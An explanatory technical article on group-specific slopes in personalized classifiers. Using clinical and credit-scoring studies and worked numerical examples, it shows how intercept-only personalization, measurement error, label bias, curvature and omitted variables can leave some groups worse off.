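# Group-specific slopes in personalized classifiers: when a separate intercept for each group is not enough

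## Group attributes, intercepts and slopes

A classifier is a rule that assigns cases to categories using recorded facts about them, called features. In a sleep clinic, the cases are patients, the features might include age, body mass index and blood pressure, and the categories are "has obstructive sleep apnea" and "does not". The label is the true category, which the clinic knows for past patients from their full sleep studies. Many classifiers first produce a probability, which the user converts to a yes or no by setting a threshold.

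Developers build such a rule from past cases, called the training data. They choose a family of rules, such as all weighted sums of the features, and a computer searches that family for the weights with the smallest average error. The average covers everybody in the training data, so a group of 500 people counts ten times as much as a group of 50. Error on the training data is usually lower than error on new patients, because the weights were fitted to the training cases. Developers therefore set some cases aside before training and measure the error on them, which is called the test error. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained on 80% of each of their medical data sets and kept 20% for testing.

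Group attributes are inputs that place a person in a group, such as sex, age band, race or HIV status. A personalized model uses them, and a generic model is trained without them. Many medical models are personalized. The SAPS II score, which predicts death in intensive care, includes AIDS among its inputs. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note that a widely used stroke score includes sex and a score for major bleeding includes alcohol use. Suriyakumar and colleagues personalized a sleep apnea screening model by age and sex, using records from 1,152 patients, 23% of whom had the condition. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) note in *To Split or Not to Split* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows creditors to consider an applicant's age if they do so fairly.

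### The log-odds scale

Clinical scores of this sort often come from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features on a scale other than probability. A weighted sum can come out as any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Logistic regression gets round this in two steps. It replaces the probability p with the odds, p/(1−p), and then takes the logarithm. Rodríguez, in *Logit Models for Binary Data*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, works through a survey of 1,607 married women in Fiji, of whom 507 used contraception. The probability is 507/1,607, or 0.316. The odds are 507/1,100, or 0.461, and the log-odds are −0.775. To return from log-odds η to a probability one computes

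$$p = \frac{e^{\eta}}{1+e^{\eta}}$$

With one feature x, the model is $\text{log-odds} = a + bx$. The intercept a is the log-odds when x is zero. The slope b is the amount added to the log-odds when x rises by one unit, which multiplies the odds by $e^b$. The same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. In Rodríguez's example, adding 0.4 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97.

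### Four models, one patient

Suppose the only feature is body mass index (BMI) and the only group attribute is sex. Let x be the number of five-point steps above a BMI of 25, so x is 0 at a BMI of 25 and 2 at a BMI of 35. The coefficients in the table are made up, and the two right-hand columns give the risk of sleep apnea for a woman and a man with a BMI of 35.

| Model | Form | Log-odds | Woman | Man |
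|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $a + bx$ | everyone: −2.1 + 1.0x | 48% | 48% |
| Intercept-only | $a_g + bx$ | women: −2.4 + 1.0x; men: −1.8 + 1.0x | 40% | 55% |
| Group-slope | $a_g + b_g x$ | women: −2.9 + 1.5x; men: −1.3 + 0.5x | 52% | 43% |
| Separate models | $a + bx$, trained once per group | women: −2.9 + 1.5x; men: −1.3 + 0.5x | 52% | 43% |

On a graph of log-odds against body mass index, the generic model is a single line. The woman's log-odds are −2.1 + 1.0 × 2 = −0.1, which corresponds to a risk of 48%. A man with the same index has the same risk because the formula does not include sex.

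The intercept-only model gives two parallel lines, with the men's 0.6 above the women's. Her log-odds become −2.4 + 2.0 = −0.4 and her risk falls to 40%. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir, 2024) describes this as the simplest and most common way to add a group in health care. Parallel lines mean that the odds ratio between groups is the same at every value of x, as the University of Toronto lecture slides *Interactions in Logistic Regression* explain. Here that ratio is $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, so a man has about 1.8 times the odds of a woman with the same index, whether the index is 22 or 45. The slides also fit such a model to the pass rates of 394 students in three mathematics courses. Each extra point of high-school average adds 0.19 to the log-odds of passing in all three courses. The elite course's line is 0.93 above the mainstream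 course's, and the catch-up course's is 1.28 below it.

Two groups with parallel lines on the log-odds scale can have different changes in risk. Under the intercept-only model, as the index rises from 30 to 35, a woman's risk rises from 20% to 40% and a man's from 31% to 55%. Her risk rises by 20 points and his by 24, although the slope is the same for both. Comparing raw percentages can therefore suggest group-specific slopes where the log-odds have none, and can miss them where they exist.

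In the group-slope model, the women's line starts lower than the men's and climbs three times as fast, so the two cross at an index of 33. At an index of 25, the woman's predicted risk is 5% and the man's is 21%; at 35, hers is 52% and his is 43%. If the clinic sends everyone above 50% for a full sleep study, the woman with an index of 35 is sent under this model but not under the other two. If the steeper line is correct, adding a separate intercept moved her estimate in the wrong direction, from 48% to 40%.

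To fit a group-slope model, developers add an interaction term, the product of the group attribute and the feature. Let g be 1 for women and 0 for men. The two lines then fit into one formula:

$$\text{log-odds} = -1.3 + 0.5x - 1.6g + 1.0\,(g \times x)$$

For men, the terms with g are zero, leaving −1.3 + 0.5x. For women, the constants add up to −2.9 and the slopes to 1.5. The coefficient on the product, 1.0, is the difference between the two slopes, so a model in which only the intercepts differ between groups is the special case where that coefficient is zero. A developer with many features can include the product for only a few of them, so that the groups share slopes on the rest. Smolyak and colleagues take one large group as the base and add a product for every combination of feature and remaining group.

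A developer can avoid products by training one logistic regression on the women's records and another on the men's. Wang and colleagues call these split classifiers and compare them with the generic model, which they call a "group-blind" classifier. When every feature has its own slope in every group and the fitting doesn't penalize large coefficients, the group-slope model and the separate models give identical predictions for every patient. This is because the total training error is the sum of the women's error and the men's error, which have no coefficients in common. Minimizing the total therefore means minimizing each part separately, which is what training two models does.

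Hoogland and colleagues (2021), in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*, write out this equivalence for two arms of a clinical trial, where the "group" is the treatment a patient received. The algebra is the same for sex or age. They also show that the equivalence breaks when developers add a penalty to keep coefficients small when data are scarce. In the joint model, the penalty applies to the difference between groups, whereas in separate models it applies to each group's own slopes, and each model has its own penalty strength. The two approaches then give different answers, and which does better depends on the data. Sharing even one slope across groups also breaks the equivalence, since the women's records then influence the men's line.

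### Encodings that change only the intercept

Group attributes are recorded as words, but a regression takes numbers as input. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 would impose an order and equal spacing that race, for example, does not have. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which Kopp, Maudet and colleagues define in *Encoding Matters* as turning a variable with k possible values into k columns, where each person has a 1 in exactly one column and 0 in the others.

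The apnea data has two sexes and three age bands (under 30, 30 to 60, over 60), which one-hot encoding turns into five columns. A woman over 60 has a 1 under "woman" and a 1 under "over 60", and her intercept is the general constant plus the weights of those two columns. (Statistical software typically drops one column per attribute because the general constant makes it redundant, and this doesn't change the predictions.) Adding the weights also forces the gap between women's and men's intercepts to be the same in all three age bands. If women are at much lower risk than men when young but at similar risk when old, the five columns cannot represent that pattern.

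Intersectional encoding removes that restriction. It has one column for each combination of attributes (six in the apnea data), and each person has a 1 in only one column. The intercept for women over 60 therefore does not depend on the intercepts for younger women or older men. With only one attribute, the two encodings are the same.

Neither one-hot nor intersectional encoding changes the slopes. Each new column adds a constant to the score for the people in that group, and no column multiplies a feature, so five more points of body mass index still add the same b to everyone's log-odds. A logistic regression with six intersectional intercepts is six parallel lines. Including "the interactions between age and sex" therefore changes only the intercepts, although readers may think it changes how the model uses the other features. Suriyakumar and colleagues compare one-hot encoding, intersectional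 encoding and separate models, and order them by the interactions they allow: none, interactions among the group attributes, and interactions between the attributes and all the features.

In a model that adds up weighted terms, one-hot group columns give each group its own intercept but not its own slopes. A random forest or a neural network can combine a group column with a feature during training, so it can learn something like group-specific slopes even if the developer supplies only these columns.

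### Measuring what a group gains

Whether a personalized model is better depends on its use, and three measures cover most uses. The error rate is the share of people whose yes-or-no prediction is wrong. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% have the condition.

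Suriyakumar and colleagues match the error rate to diagnostic tests, the AUC to triage, where staff need to know whom to see first, and calibration to risk scores that doctors and patients will read as probabilities. The same model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Subtracting a constant from every woman's log-odds doesn't change the ranking among women, so their AUC stays the same, but their error rate and calibration may change a good deal. A single-feature model that personalizes only the intercept therefore cannot improve the ranking of patients within a group, except where the shared slope has the wrong sign.

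The gain of a group is the generic model's error in that group minus the personalized model's error there:

$$\text{gain}_g = \text{error}_g(\text{generic}) - \text{error}_g(\text{personalized})$$

A group's gain is positive if its predictions improved when the model used its attribute, and negative if they got worse. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction for any measure on which lower is better, and negates the AUC so that it fits. In the apnea training data of Suriyakumar and colleagues, the generic logistic regression misclassified 38.1% of the 48 women under 30, and the model with one-hot columns for age and sex misclassified 26.8%, a gain of 11.3 percentage points. For all 1,152 patients together, the error fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, a gain of one point. This overall gain is a size-weighted average of the groups' gains,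 which can differ widely from it.

Developers commonly expect none of those gains to be negative. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the spread of group attributes in prediction models to a belief that personalization "can only improve performance". Cornelis and colleagues write that people who supply the information tend to assume the same about their own predictions. The belief is medically plausible, because heart disease follows different patterns in men and women, and models of cardiovascular risk often predict better when sex is an input.

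A personalized model with all its group coefficients set to zero is the generic model, so the best personalized model cannot have a higher average error on the training data than the best generic model. Wang and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the classifier, training a separate classifier for each group never harms any group, because the best classifier for women is at least as good for women as any classifier that also has to serve men.

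Neither argument covers the usual case, a logistic regression trained on a few thousand records in which only the intercept varies by group. The search argument concerns the average over all patients, and Wang and colleagues' result requires a separate classifier for each group and ample data to train it. A group can therefore still do worse with personalization, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found groups that did.

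## What makes a feature's slope differ between groups

A model whose groups differ only in their intercepts is wrong when a feature's slope also differs between groups. Whether to expect such a difference depends partly on the role the group attribute plays in producing the outcome. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) describes two such roles, moderator and mediator, which psychologists had been confusing.

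### Moderators and mediators

A moderator changes the strength or direction of the relation between a feature and the outcome. One of Baron and Kenny's examples is a 1966 finding by the psychologist Martin Fishbein that intentions predict behavior better for women than for men, which makes sex a moderator. For a numerical outcome Y, a feature X and a group attribute G coded 0 or 1, the equation is

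$$Y = a + bX + cG + dXG$$

The slope is b in the group with G = 0 and b + d in the group with G = 1. This is the interaction formula from the sleep apnea example, with Y in place of the log-odds.

A mediator is a variable through which a feature exerts part of its effect. Here X changes G, and G changes Y:

$$G = \alpha_0 + \alpha X, \qquad Y = a + bX + cG$$

Substituting the first equation into the second shows what happens when a developer leaves G out:

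$$Y = (a + c\alpha_0) + (b + c\alpha)X$$

Suppose X is body mass index in five-point steps, G is diabetes and Y is systolic blood pressure. In this made-up example, each step adds 2 mmHg directly and raises the chance of diabetes by 10 percentage points, and diabetes adds 10 mmHg. A model without diabetes status has a slope of 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3. A model with diabetes status has a slope of 2 in both groups. The lines are parallel, so the correct model adds G with a common slope.

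Suriyakumar and colleagues give tasks where group attributes "act as mediators or moderators" as an example of when models need group-specific slopes. This is true of moderators by definition, but not of mediators in general, because the slope of X is b in both groups however strongly X affects G. Accordingly, Baron and Kenny's procedure for establishing mediation uses three regressions (G on X, Y on X, and Y on both), none of which includes the product of X and G.

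Many group attributes cannot be mediators. A higher body mass index does not change a patient's sex or race. If there is a causal link, it runs from sex to body mass, and the feature then mediates part of the effect of sex. That also leaves the lines parallel unless something else makes their slopes differ. A feature could plausibly influence other attributes, such as diabetes, HIV status and smoking.

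A variable can be a mediator and a moderator at once. The older mediation methods assumed that it could not, as the *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains. The guide recommends a "4-way decomposition" by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which covers both roles. Add the product term dXG to the mediator's outcome equation and let X rise from 0 to 1. The total change in Y is then

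$$b + d\alpha_0 + d\alpha + c\alpha$$

The term b is the effect that doesn't involve G, dα₀ is interaction with the G that was present anyway, dα is interaction with the G that X caused, and cα is mediation alone. In the blood pressure example, suppose that 20% of people have diabetes at the starting weight and that each step adds an extra 1 mmHg in people with diabetes. The total is 2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1 = 3.3 mmHg. The slope is 2 without diabetes and 3 with it, and that difference comes entirely from d. A developer who only wants predictions therefore needs to know whether d is zero, but not whether G is a mediator.

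### Why slopes move when a logistic regression gains a group attribute

In the linear example, adding diabetes status to the model lowered the slope of X from 3 to 2, and this drop of 1 equals the mediated effect cα. Slope changes in a logistic regression can't be read the same way, because adding G can change the slope of X even when X and G are independent.

Take a yes-or-no feature that is equally common in two groups of equal size:

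| | Risk without the feature | Risk with the feature | Rise in risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.25 |
| Group B | 30% | 49% | 19 points | 2.25 |
| Both together | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 2.11 |

The feature multiplies the odds by 2.25 in each group, a slope of 0.81 on the log-odds scale. The generic model gives an odds ratio of 2.11 and a slope of 0.75. Its slope is smaller because averaging probabilities across the groups and then converting to odds gives a different result from converting first. There is no mediation, and the feature isn't a proxy for the group, since it is equally common in both.

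The gap can be much larger. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) describe a randomly assigned treatment that multiplies the odds by 10 at every value of a second variable. When the analyst leaves that variable out, the odds ratio drops to about 1.6. Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. In *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) explain that logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29, so adding a variable that helps predict the outcome increases the total variance and moves the other coefficients away from zero.

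So if a slope grows when a developer adds group intercepts, that isn't evidence that the groups have different slopes. It isn't good evidence about mediation either, because, as *Making apples from oranges* warns, the change in an estimate in traditional mediation analysis mixes mediation with noncollapsibility.

### Interaction depends on the scale

The table also shows why "the effect is stronger in group B" is incomplete unless the scale is given. The feature adds 19 points of risk in group B and 10 in group A, but it multiplies the risk by 1.6 in group B and 2.0 in group A. On the log-odds scale, its effect is the same in both groups.

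A data set on lung cancer has the same feature. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use figures on smoking and earlier asbestos exposure:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Smoking adds 0.8 percentage points of risk without asbestos and 3.8 with it, but it multiplies the odds by 8.7 without asbestos and by 7.0 with it. In a logistic regression, the slope for smoking is therefore slightly smaller in the asbestos group, even though smoking adds more risk there. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if two factors both affect the outcome, they must interact on some scale, so saying that they interact means little unless the scale is given.

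Which scale to use depends on the purpose. For deciding whom to treat, VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at differences in risk. In their example, a drug raises the chance of cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance of cure by 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second.

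Whether a logistic regression needs group slopes depends on whether a feature's effect differs between groups on the log-odds scale. A developer who reads that a risk factor "matters more" for some group should check which scale the claim refers to before adding a product term.

### A real difference in effect

Several things can make the groups' lines non-parallel on the log-odds scale in the training data, and group-specific slopes are the right response to only some of them.

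The simplest cause is that the feature affects the outcome more strongly in one group. For example, smoking may raise the risk of lung cancer more in people exposed to asbestos, and a drug may work better in people with a particular gene. In such cases, the model only needs a product term between the feature and the group. The group's slope should also hold for new patients, as long as the biology or behavior behind it is the same for them.

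Real differences are hard to establish from a fitted model because the other causes can produce the same coefficients. A product term of 0.5 could come from physiology or from bad record-keeping, and statistical tests for slope differences don't distinguish the two.

### A feature that is noisier in one group

Suppose the clinic records a value w that equals the true feature x plus random error u. The reliability λ is the share of the variance in w that comes from x. The slope that a linear regression finds on the recorded value is

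$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)} = b\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(u)} = \lambda b$$

In logistic regression, as in linear regression, measurement error multiplies the slope by roughly the feature's reliability, unless the slope is large. Suppose a clinic weighs its female patients but asks the men for their weight on a questionnaire, and the recorded weights have a reliability of 0.9 for women and 0.6 for men. If the true slope is 1.0 in both groups, the fitted slopes are about 0.9 and 0.6. A man whose recorded weight is two units above the men's average has a true weight that is, on average, only 1.2 units above it. For a woman two units above the women's average, the figure is 1.8.

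Baron and Kenny advise researchers to estimate the reliability in each group and correct the slopes for it, which turns 0.9 and 0.6 back into 1.0 and 1.0. That is right for someone who asks whether weight affects men and women differently. It is wrong for someone who has to predict from the questionnaire, because 0.6 is the proper weight for a number that unreliable. (Baron and Kenny also advise against comparing correlations between groups, because these change with the spread of the feature and with errors in the outcome.)

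Group slopes therefore make the best use of the noisy value, but they cannot restore the information lost to noise. With a reliability of 0.6, the recorded feature explains only 60% of the variance that the true feature would. The clinic could fix this fully by weighing the men, but the slope of 0.6 would then be out of date and the developer would have to refit the model.

#### Recorded family history and colorectal cancer

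In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a feature whose quality probably differs by race. A family history of colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but earlier studies had found that White patients' family histories are better known and documented. They used data from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mainly at community health centers in twelve southeastern US states. Their sample contained 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults aged 40 to 74 with no history of the disease. Over ten years, 1.5% of the Black and 1.3% of the White participants developed it.

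Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often answered that they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although their cancer rate was higher. In logistic regressions fitted separately to each group with age and family history, a reported history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for White participants and by 0.98 for Black participants.

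Zink and colleagues then compared two models built on the inputs of a risk tool from the US National Institutes of Health, among them age, sex, past screening and lifestyle. The race-blind model is a generic model. The race-adjusted model has an intercept for race and one product term, race times family history. All other slopes are shared. The coefficients give these odds of cancer, relative to a White participant with no reported history and the same other inputs:

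| | Race-blind | Race-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind slope is too small for White participants and too large for Black participants, for whom a reported history carried almost no information.

In the half of the data that Zink and colleagues held out, the race-adjusted model had a higher AUC than the race-blind model for Black participants (0.611 versus 0.608) and for all participants together (0.613 versus 0.606). For White participants, the AUC was about the same (0.613 versus 0.612). The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and the race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both groups. Adjusting for race also raised the share of Black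 participants in the riskier half of the sample from 66.1% to 74.4%.

Zink and colleagues didn't fit an intercept-only model, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the group slope from that of the group intercept. But 94% of the Black participants reported no family history, and the product term is zero for them, so the better calibration and the larger share among high-risk participants must come mostly from the intercept. The slope is probably responsible for the small AUC gain among Black participants, since an intercept doesn't change the ranking within a group.

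It is also doubtful that under-reporting alone explains the flat slope. People who fail to report a history are counted in the "no" category and raise its risk, but a few of them raise it very little. If the true odds ratio were 1.80 in both groups, more than 40% of the Black participants without a reported history would need to have one to bring the ratio down to 1.34, the top of the 95% confidence interval for Black participants in the race-adjusted model. Some of the reported histories may also be wrong, or another cause may be at work. Zink and colleagues checked several other explanations, and the pattern held when they added education, income and insurance, coded the "don't know" answers in other ways, or changed the definition of the cancer outcome. They conclude only that under-reporting is an important contributor.

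The product term works for prediction whatever the cause of the difference in slopes, but the cause matters a great deal when deciding what to do next. If the slopes differ because Black patients' family histories are poorly recorded, better interviews would produce histories that help find those at high risk, and no coefficient can supply that missing information.

#### Credit files

Group slopes achieve little when noise affects most of the data and not just one feature, as in credit scoring. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked US credit reports from 2009 to 2017 with information on income and on race or ethnicity, which they inferred from names and addresses. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the outcome was falling at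 least 90 days behind on another loan, such as a credit card or car loan, within 24 months.

The AUC of the score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest. The line relating the log-odds of default to the score was also flatter for these groups, as the reliability formula predicts for a noisier score.

A developer could give each group its own intercept and slope on the score, so that the same score would no longer imply the wrong default risk for one group. (For race this is hypothetical, because US law forbids its use in credit scoring.) The AUC within each group would not change, because multiplying a score by a positive number and adding a constant keeps everyone in the same order. Group slopes can improve the ranking within each group only if the model has several features and can shift weight from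 the noisy ones to the cleaner ones.

Blattner and Nelson tested that possibility too. They trained their own default models on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. One was a logistic regression with 35 features from the credit report. The others were a random forest and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each with 219 features. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in training had a meaningful effect on the accuracy gap. When they cut the non-minority training sample to the size of the minority one, accuracy for non-minority applicants didn't drop much, so the smaller minority sample doesn't fully explain the result.

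Blattner and Nelson's explanation is that the separate models came out nearly the same, with the same features mattering in the same direction and to a similar degree. A short credit history is a weak guide to default for anybody, and minority applicants more often have one. The AUC of the commercial score was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. It was also lower for people who had defaulted before. They sorted applicants into nine types by the length of the file, the presence of a mortgage and past defaults. Differences between groups in the mix of types explained 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past default, and may reflect incomes that are more exposed to shocks.

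Blattner and Nelson acknowledge that the decomposition is approximate, but the failure of separate models is direct evidence that different weights would not close the gap, so the remedy has to be better data. Their model of mortgage lending implies that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Lenders could get better data by approving some people with fairly low scores and seeing who repays, as Blattner suggested in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

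### A label that means different things

Errors can also be in the label. Suppose that the true risk of sleep apnea is 20% at a body mass index of 25 and 40% at an index of 35, in two groups alike. The odds ratio between the two weights is 2.7. In group A, doctors find every case. What the training data show for group B depends on how its doctors go wrong:

| Group B's diagnoses | Recorded risk at 25 | Recorded risk at 35 | Odds ratio |
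|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20% | 40% | 2.7 |
| Doctors miss half the cases at every weight | 10% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Doctors miss half the cases at 25 and a tenth at 35 | 10% | 36% | 5.1 |
| One label in ten is wrong, at random | 26% | 42% | 2.1 |

When doctors suspect apnea mainly in heavy patients, the slope for body mass looks roughly two-thirds steeper on the log-odds scale. Random diagnostic errors make it look flatter. If doctors miss the same share of cases at every weight, the missed cases mainly bias the intercept, and for a rare disease they barely affect the slope.

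Group slopes are harmful here because a group-slope model fits group B's diagnoses closely and so reproduces the doctors' habits. A light patient in group B gets a low score because doctors have overlooked patients like her. Testing on new patients doesn't reveal the problem if the same doctors supplied the test labels. The group's gain will look positive while the model's predictions of the actual disease for that group get worse.

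One program used an algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra services. The algorithm treated health care use as a measure of illness, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Letting the slopes differ by race would probably have worsened this underestimate, because the model would have fit Black patients' lower use of care more closely.

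The remedy is a label that means the same thing in every group, such as the result of a sleep study given to a random sample of patients, whether or not a doctor suspected apnea. Where that is impossible, a developer can at least refit the model with other definitions of the outcome, as Zink and colleagues did. Blattner and Nelson similarly worried that minority borrowers might default more often on payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus don't cover. They added records from a bureau that does, and the accuracy gap stayed the same.

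### A curved relation seen over different ranges

A feature can have the same curved relation to the outcome in every group and still appear to have different slopes. Let x be the number of five-point steps above a body mass index of 20, and suppose that for everyone

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 0.2x^2$$

Suppose the men's values are spread symmetrically around an average of 25 (x = 1) and the women's around an average of 30 (x = 2). The straight line that best fits this curve within each group has a slope of 2 × 0.2 × the group's average x, which is 0.4 for men and 0.8 for women. A linear model with a product term for sex and body mass will have a body mass slope twice as large for women, even though the curve's formula doesn't include sex.

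The remedy here is to add x² to the model with one coefficient for everyone. The difference in slopes then disappears, and the model needs no product term. Group slopes are a poor substitute because they fit only near each group's average. If the men's values have a standard deviation of one step, then for a man with an index of 40 their line gives log-odds of −1.4 (a 20% risk), while the curve gives 0.2 (55%). Developers should therefore let a feature's effect curve before they let its slope differ by group, especially if the groups differ a lot in their typical values, as age bands do for almost all medical features.

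### An omitted variable

Suppose that neck size also predicts apnea and that the clinic doesn't record it. In each group, the slope on body mass then includes part of the effect of neck size:

$$\text{slope}_g = b + c\,\delta_g$$

Here b is the slope of body mass itself, c is the effect of neck size, and δ is how much neck size rises with body mass in group g. The algebra is the same as for a mediator, except that δ can differ between groups. With made-up values of b = 0.5, c = 0.25 per centimeter, and a rise of 2 cm per step in men and 1 cm in women, the slopes are 1.0 and 0.75. If the clinic measures necks, both slopes become 0.5. (The formula is exact for a linear regression and approximate for a logistic one.)

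Logistic regression has a second route to the same result. An omitted variable flattens the slope even if it is unrelated to the feature, and it does so more in the group where it varies more. From the fixed variance of 3.29 in Schuster and colleagues' explanation, the slope shrinks by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29 + V_g}}$$

where V is the variance that the omitted variable contributes to the log-odds in group g. With a variance of 1 in one group and 4 in the other, a true slope of 1.0 becomes about 0.88 and 0.67.

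Group slopes improve predictions in both situations because they give each group the weight that suits the available features. They are less reliable when the model is used elsewhere. If body mass and neck size are correlated differently at another hospital, the men's slope of 1.0 will be wrong there, while a model that contains both features would still be right.

The slope may also depend on an omitted variable rather than on the group itself. Baron and Kenny imagine a teaching method that works better for one racial group than for another, and suggest that the difference could come from anxiety, if Black children feel more anxious about being judged in middle-class classrooms. A model with a slope for each race estimates the same benefit for a calm child and an anxious child of the same race. If the school measures anxiety and the developer lets the slope depend on it instead, the two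 children get different estimates, and the model may no longer need a slope for each race.

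## How a shared slope leaves a group worse off

When slopes differ between groups and the developer adds only intercepts, the computer still has to choose one slope for everyone. It chooses the slope with the lowest total error, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

$$\text{error} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{error}_g$$

Here n is the number of people in the training data and n_g the number in group g. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *BRIDGE the Gap* that the same fractions apply to the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight in the model. In their data on automated scoring of school science answers, high-scoring answers by English learners make up less than 1% of the total, so they have almost no influence on the model's boundary for a high score.

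Much more flexible models have the same problem. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated four groups, two with 45% of the training data each and two with 5% each. They used TabPFN, a pretrained neural network that predicts a new case by weighing labeled training cases. In a test set with equal numbers from each group, its accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% in the worst group. For the median test case from a large group, 97% of the weight fell on training cases from the same group, compared with 23% for the median case from a small group.

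A group gets a poor slope because it has a small share of the data, but adding intercepts can make its predictions worse than before only if the intercepts change the shared slope. In the generic model, all groups share one slope and one cut-off, and the best slope under that restriction may happen to suit group B. Once each group has its own cut-off, a different slope may prevent many errors in the other groups, and training switches to it because the total error falls. Group B then has the wrong slope, and its new intercept can't make up for it.

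Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of three groups and two features. The ideal classifier has these scores, with a positive prediction when the score is above zero:

$$\text{A: } t_A + w\cdot x \qquad \text{B: } t_B + w_B\cdot x \qquad \text{C: } t_C + w\cdot x$$

Each group needs its own intercept t, and B also needs its own slopes. A model with one-hot group columns has all three intercepts but only one set of slopes, w. It does better than the generic model for A and C but worse for B.

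### Fifty-six people in three groups

The drawing has no error counts, but a reader can check every rule by hand in a smaller example with one feature, x, which runs from 1 to 4. "Positive" means the person has the condition.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (20 people) | 10 negative | 10 positive | | |
| Group B (16 people) | 4 positive | 4 positive | 4 negative | 4 negative |
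| Group C (20 people) | | | 10 negative | 10 positive |

In groups A and C, a higher x is associated with having the condition, though the threshold differs between the two groups. The association is reversed in group B.

With a single feature, a linear classifier is just a cut-off. The score is a + bx, and the prediction is positive when the score is above zero. If the slope b is positive, that means everyone above −a/b, and if b is negative, everyone below it. A generic model has eight possible rules:

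| Positive prediction for | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | **20** |
| x ≥ 2 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| x = 4 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| Everyone | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Nobody | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| x = 1 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| x ≤ 3 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 34 |
| x ≥ 3 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 36 |

The best rule has a negative slope and makes 20 errors, none of them in group B. A positive slope does badly because no single cut-off works for both A, which needs one between 1 and 2, and C, which needs one between 3 and 4.

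An intercept-only model removes that obstacle. Each group now has its own cut-off, and only the sign of the slope is common to all three:

| Shared slope | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 8 | 0 | **8** |
| Negative | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Zero | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 |

Training therefore changes the slope from negative to positive. This saves 20 errors in groups A and C and costs 8 in group B.

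The intercept can't fix the problem for B because it only moves the cut-off. With a positive slope, B's cut-off can lie below 1, between two neighboring values, or above 4. From the lowest cut-off to the highest, these five positions give 8, 12, 16, 12 and 8 errors. The best that training can do is place the cut-off below 1 or above 4, which gives all 16 people the same prediction. If that prediction is "positive", eight healthy people go for further tests, and if it is "negative", the clinic misses eight cases. Either way, the model makes no use of x for group B, although x perfectly separates B's sick from its healthy.

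In the group-slope model, A and C have positive slopes, B has a negative one, and nobody gets a wrong prediction.

| | Generic | Intercept-only | Gain | Group-slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 0% | +50 points | 0% |
| Group B | 0% | 50% | −50 points | 0% |
| Group C | 50% | 0% | +50 points | 0% |
| Everyone | 36% | 14% | +21 points | 0% |

A developer who compares only the last row sees the error fall by more than half.

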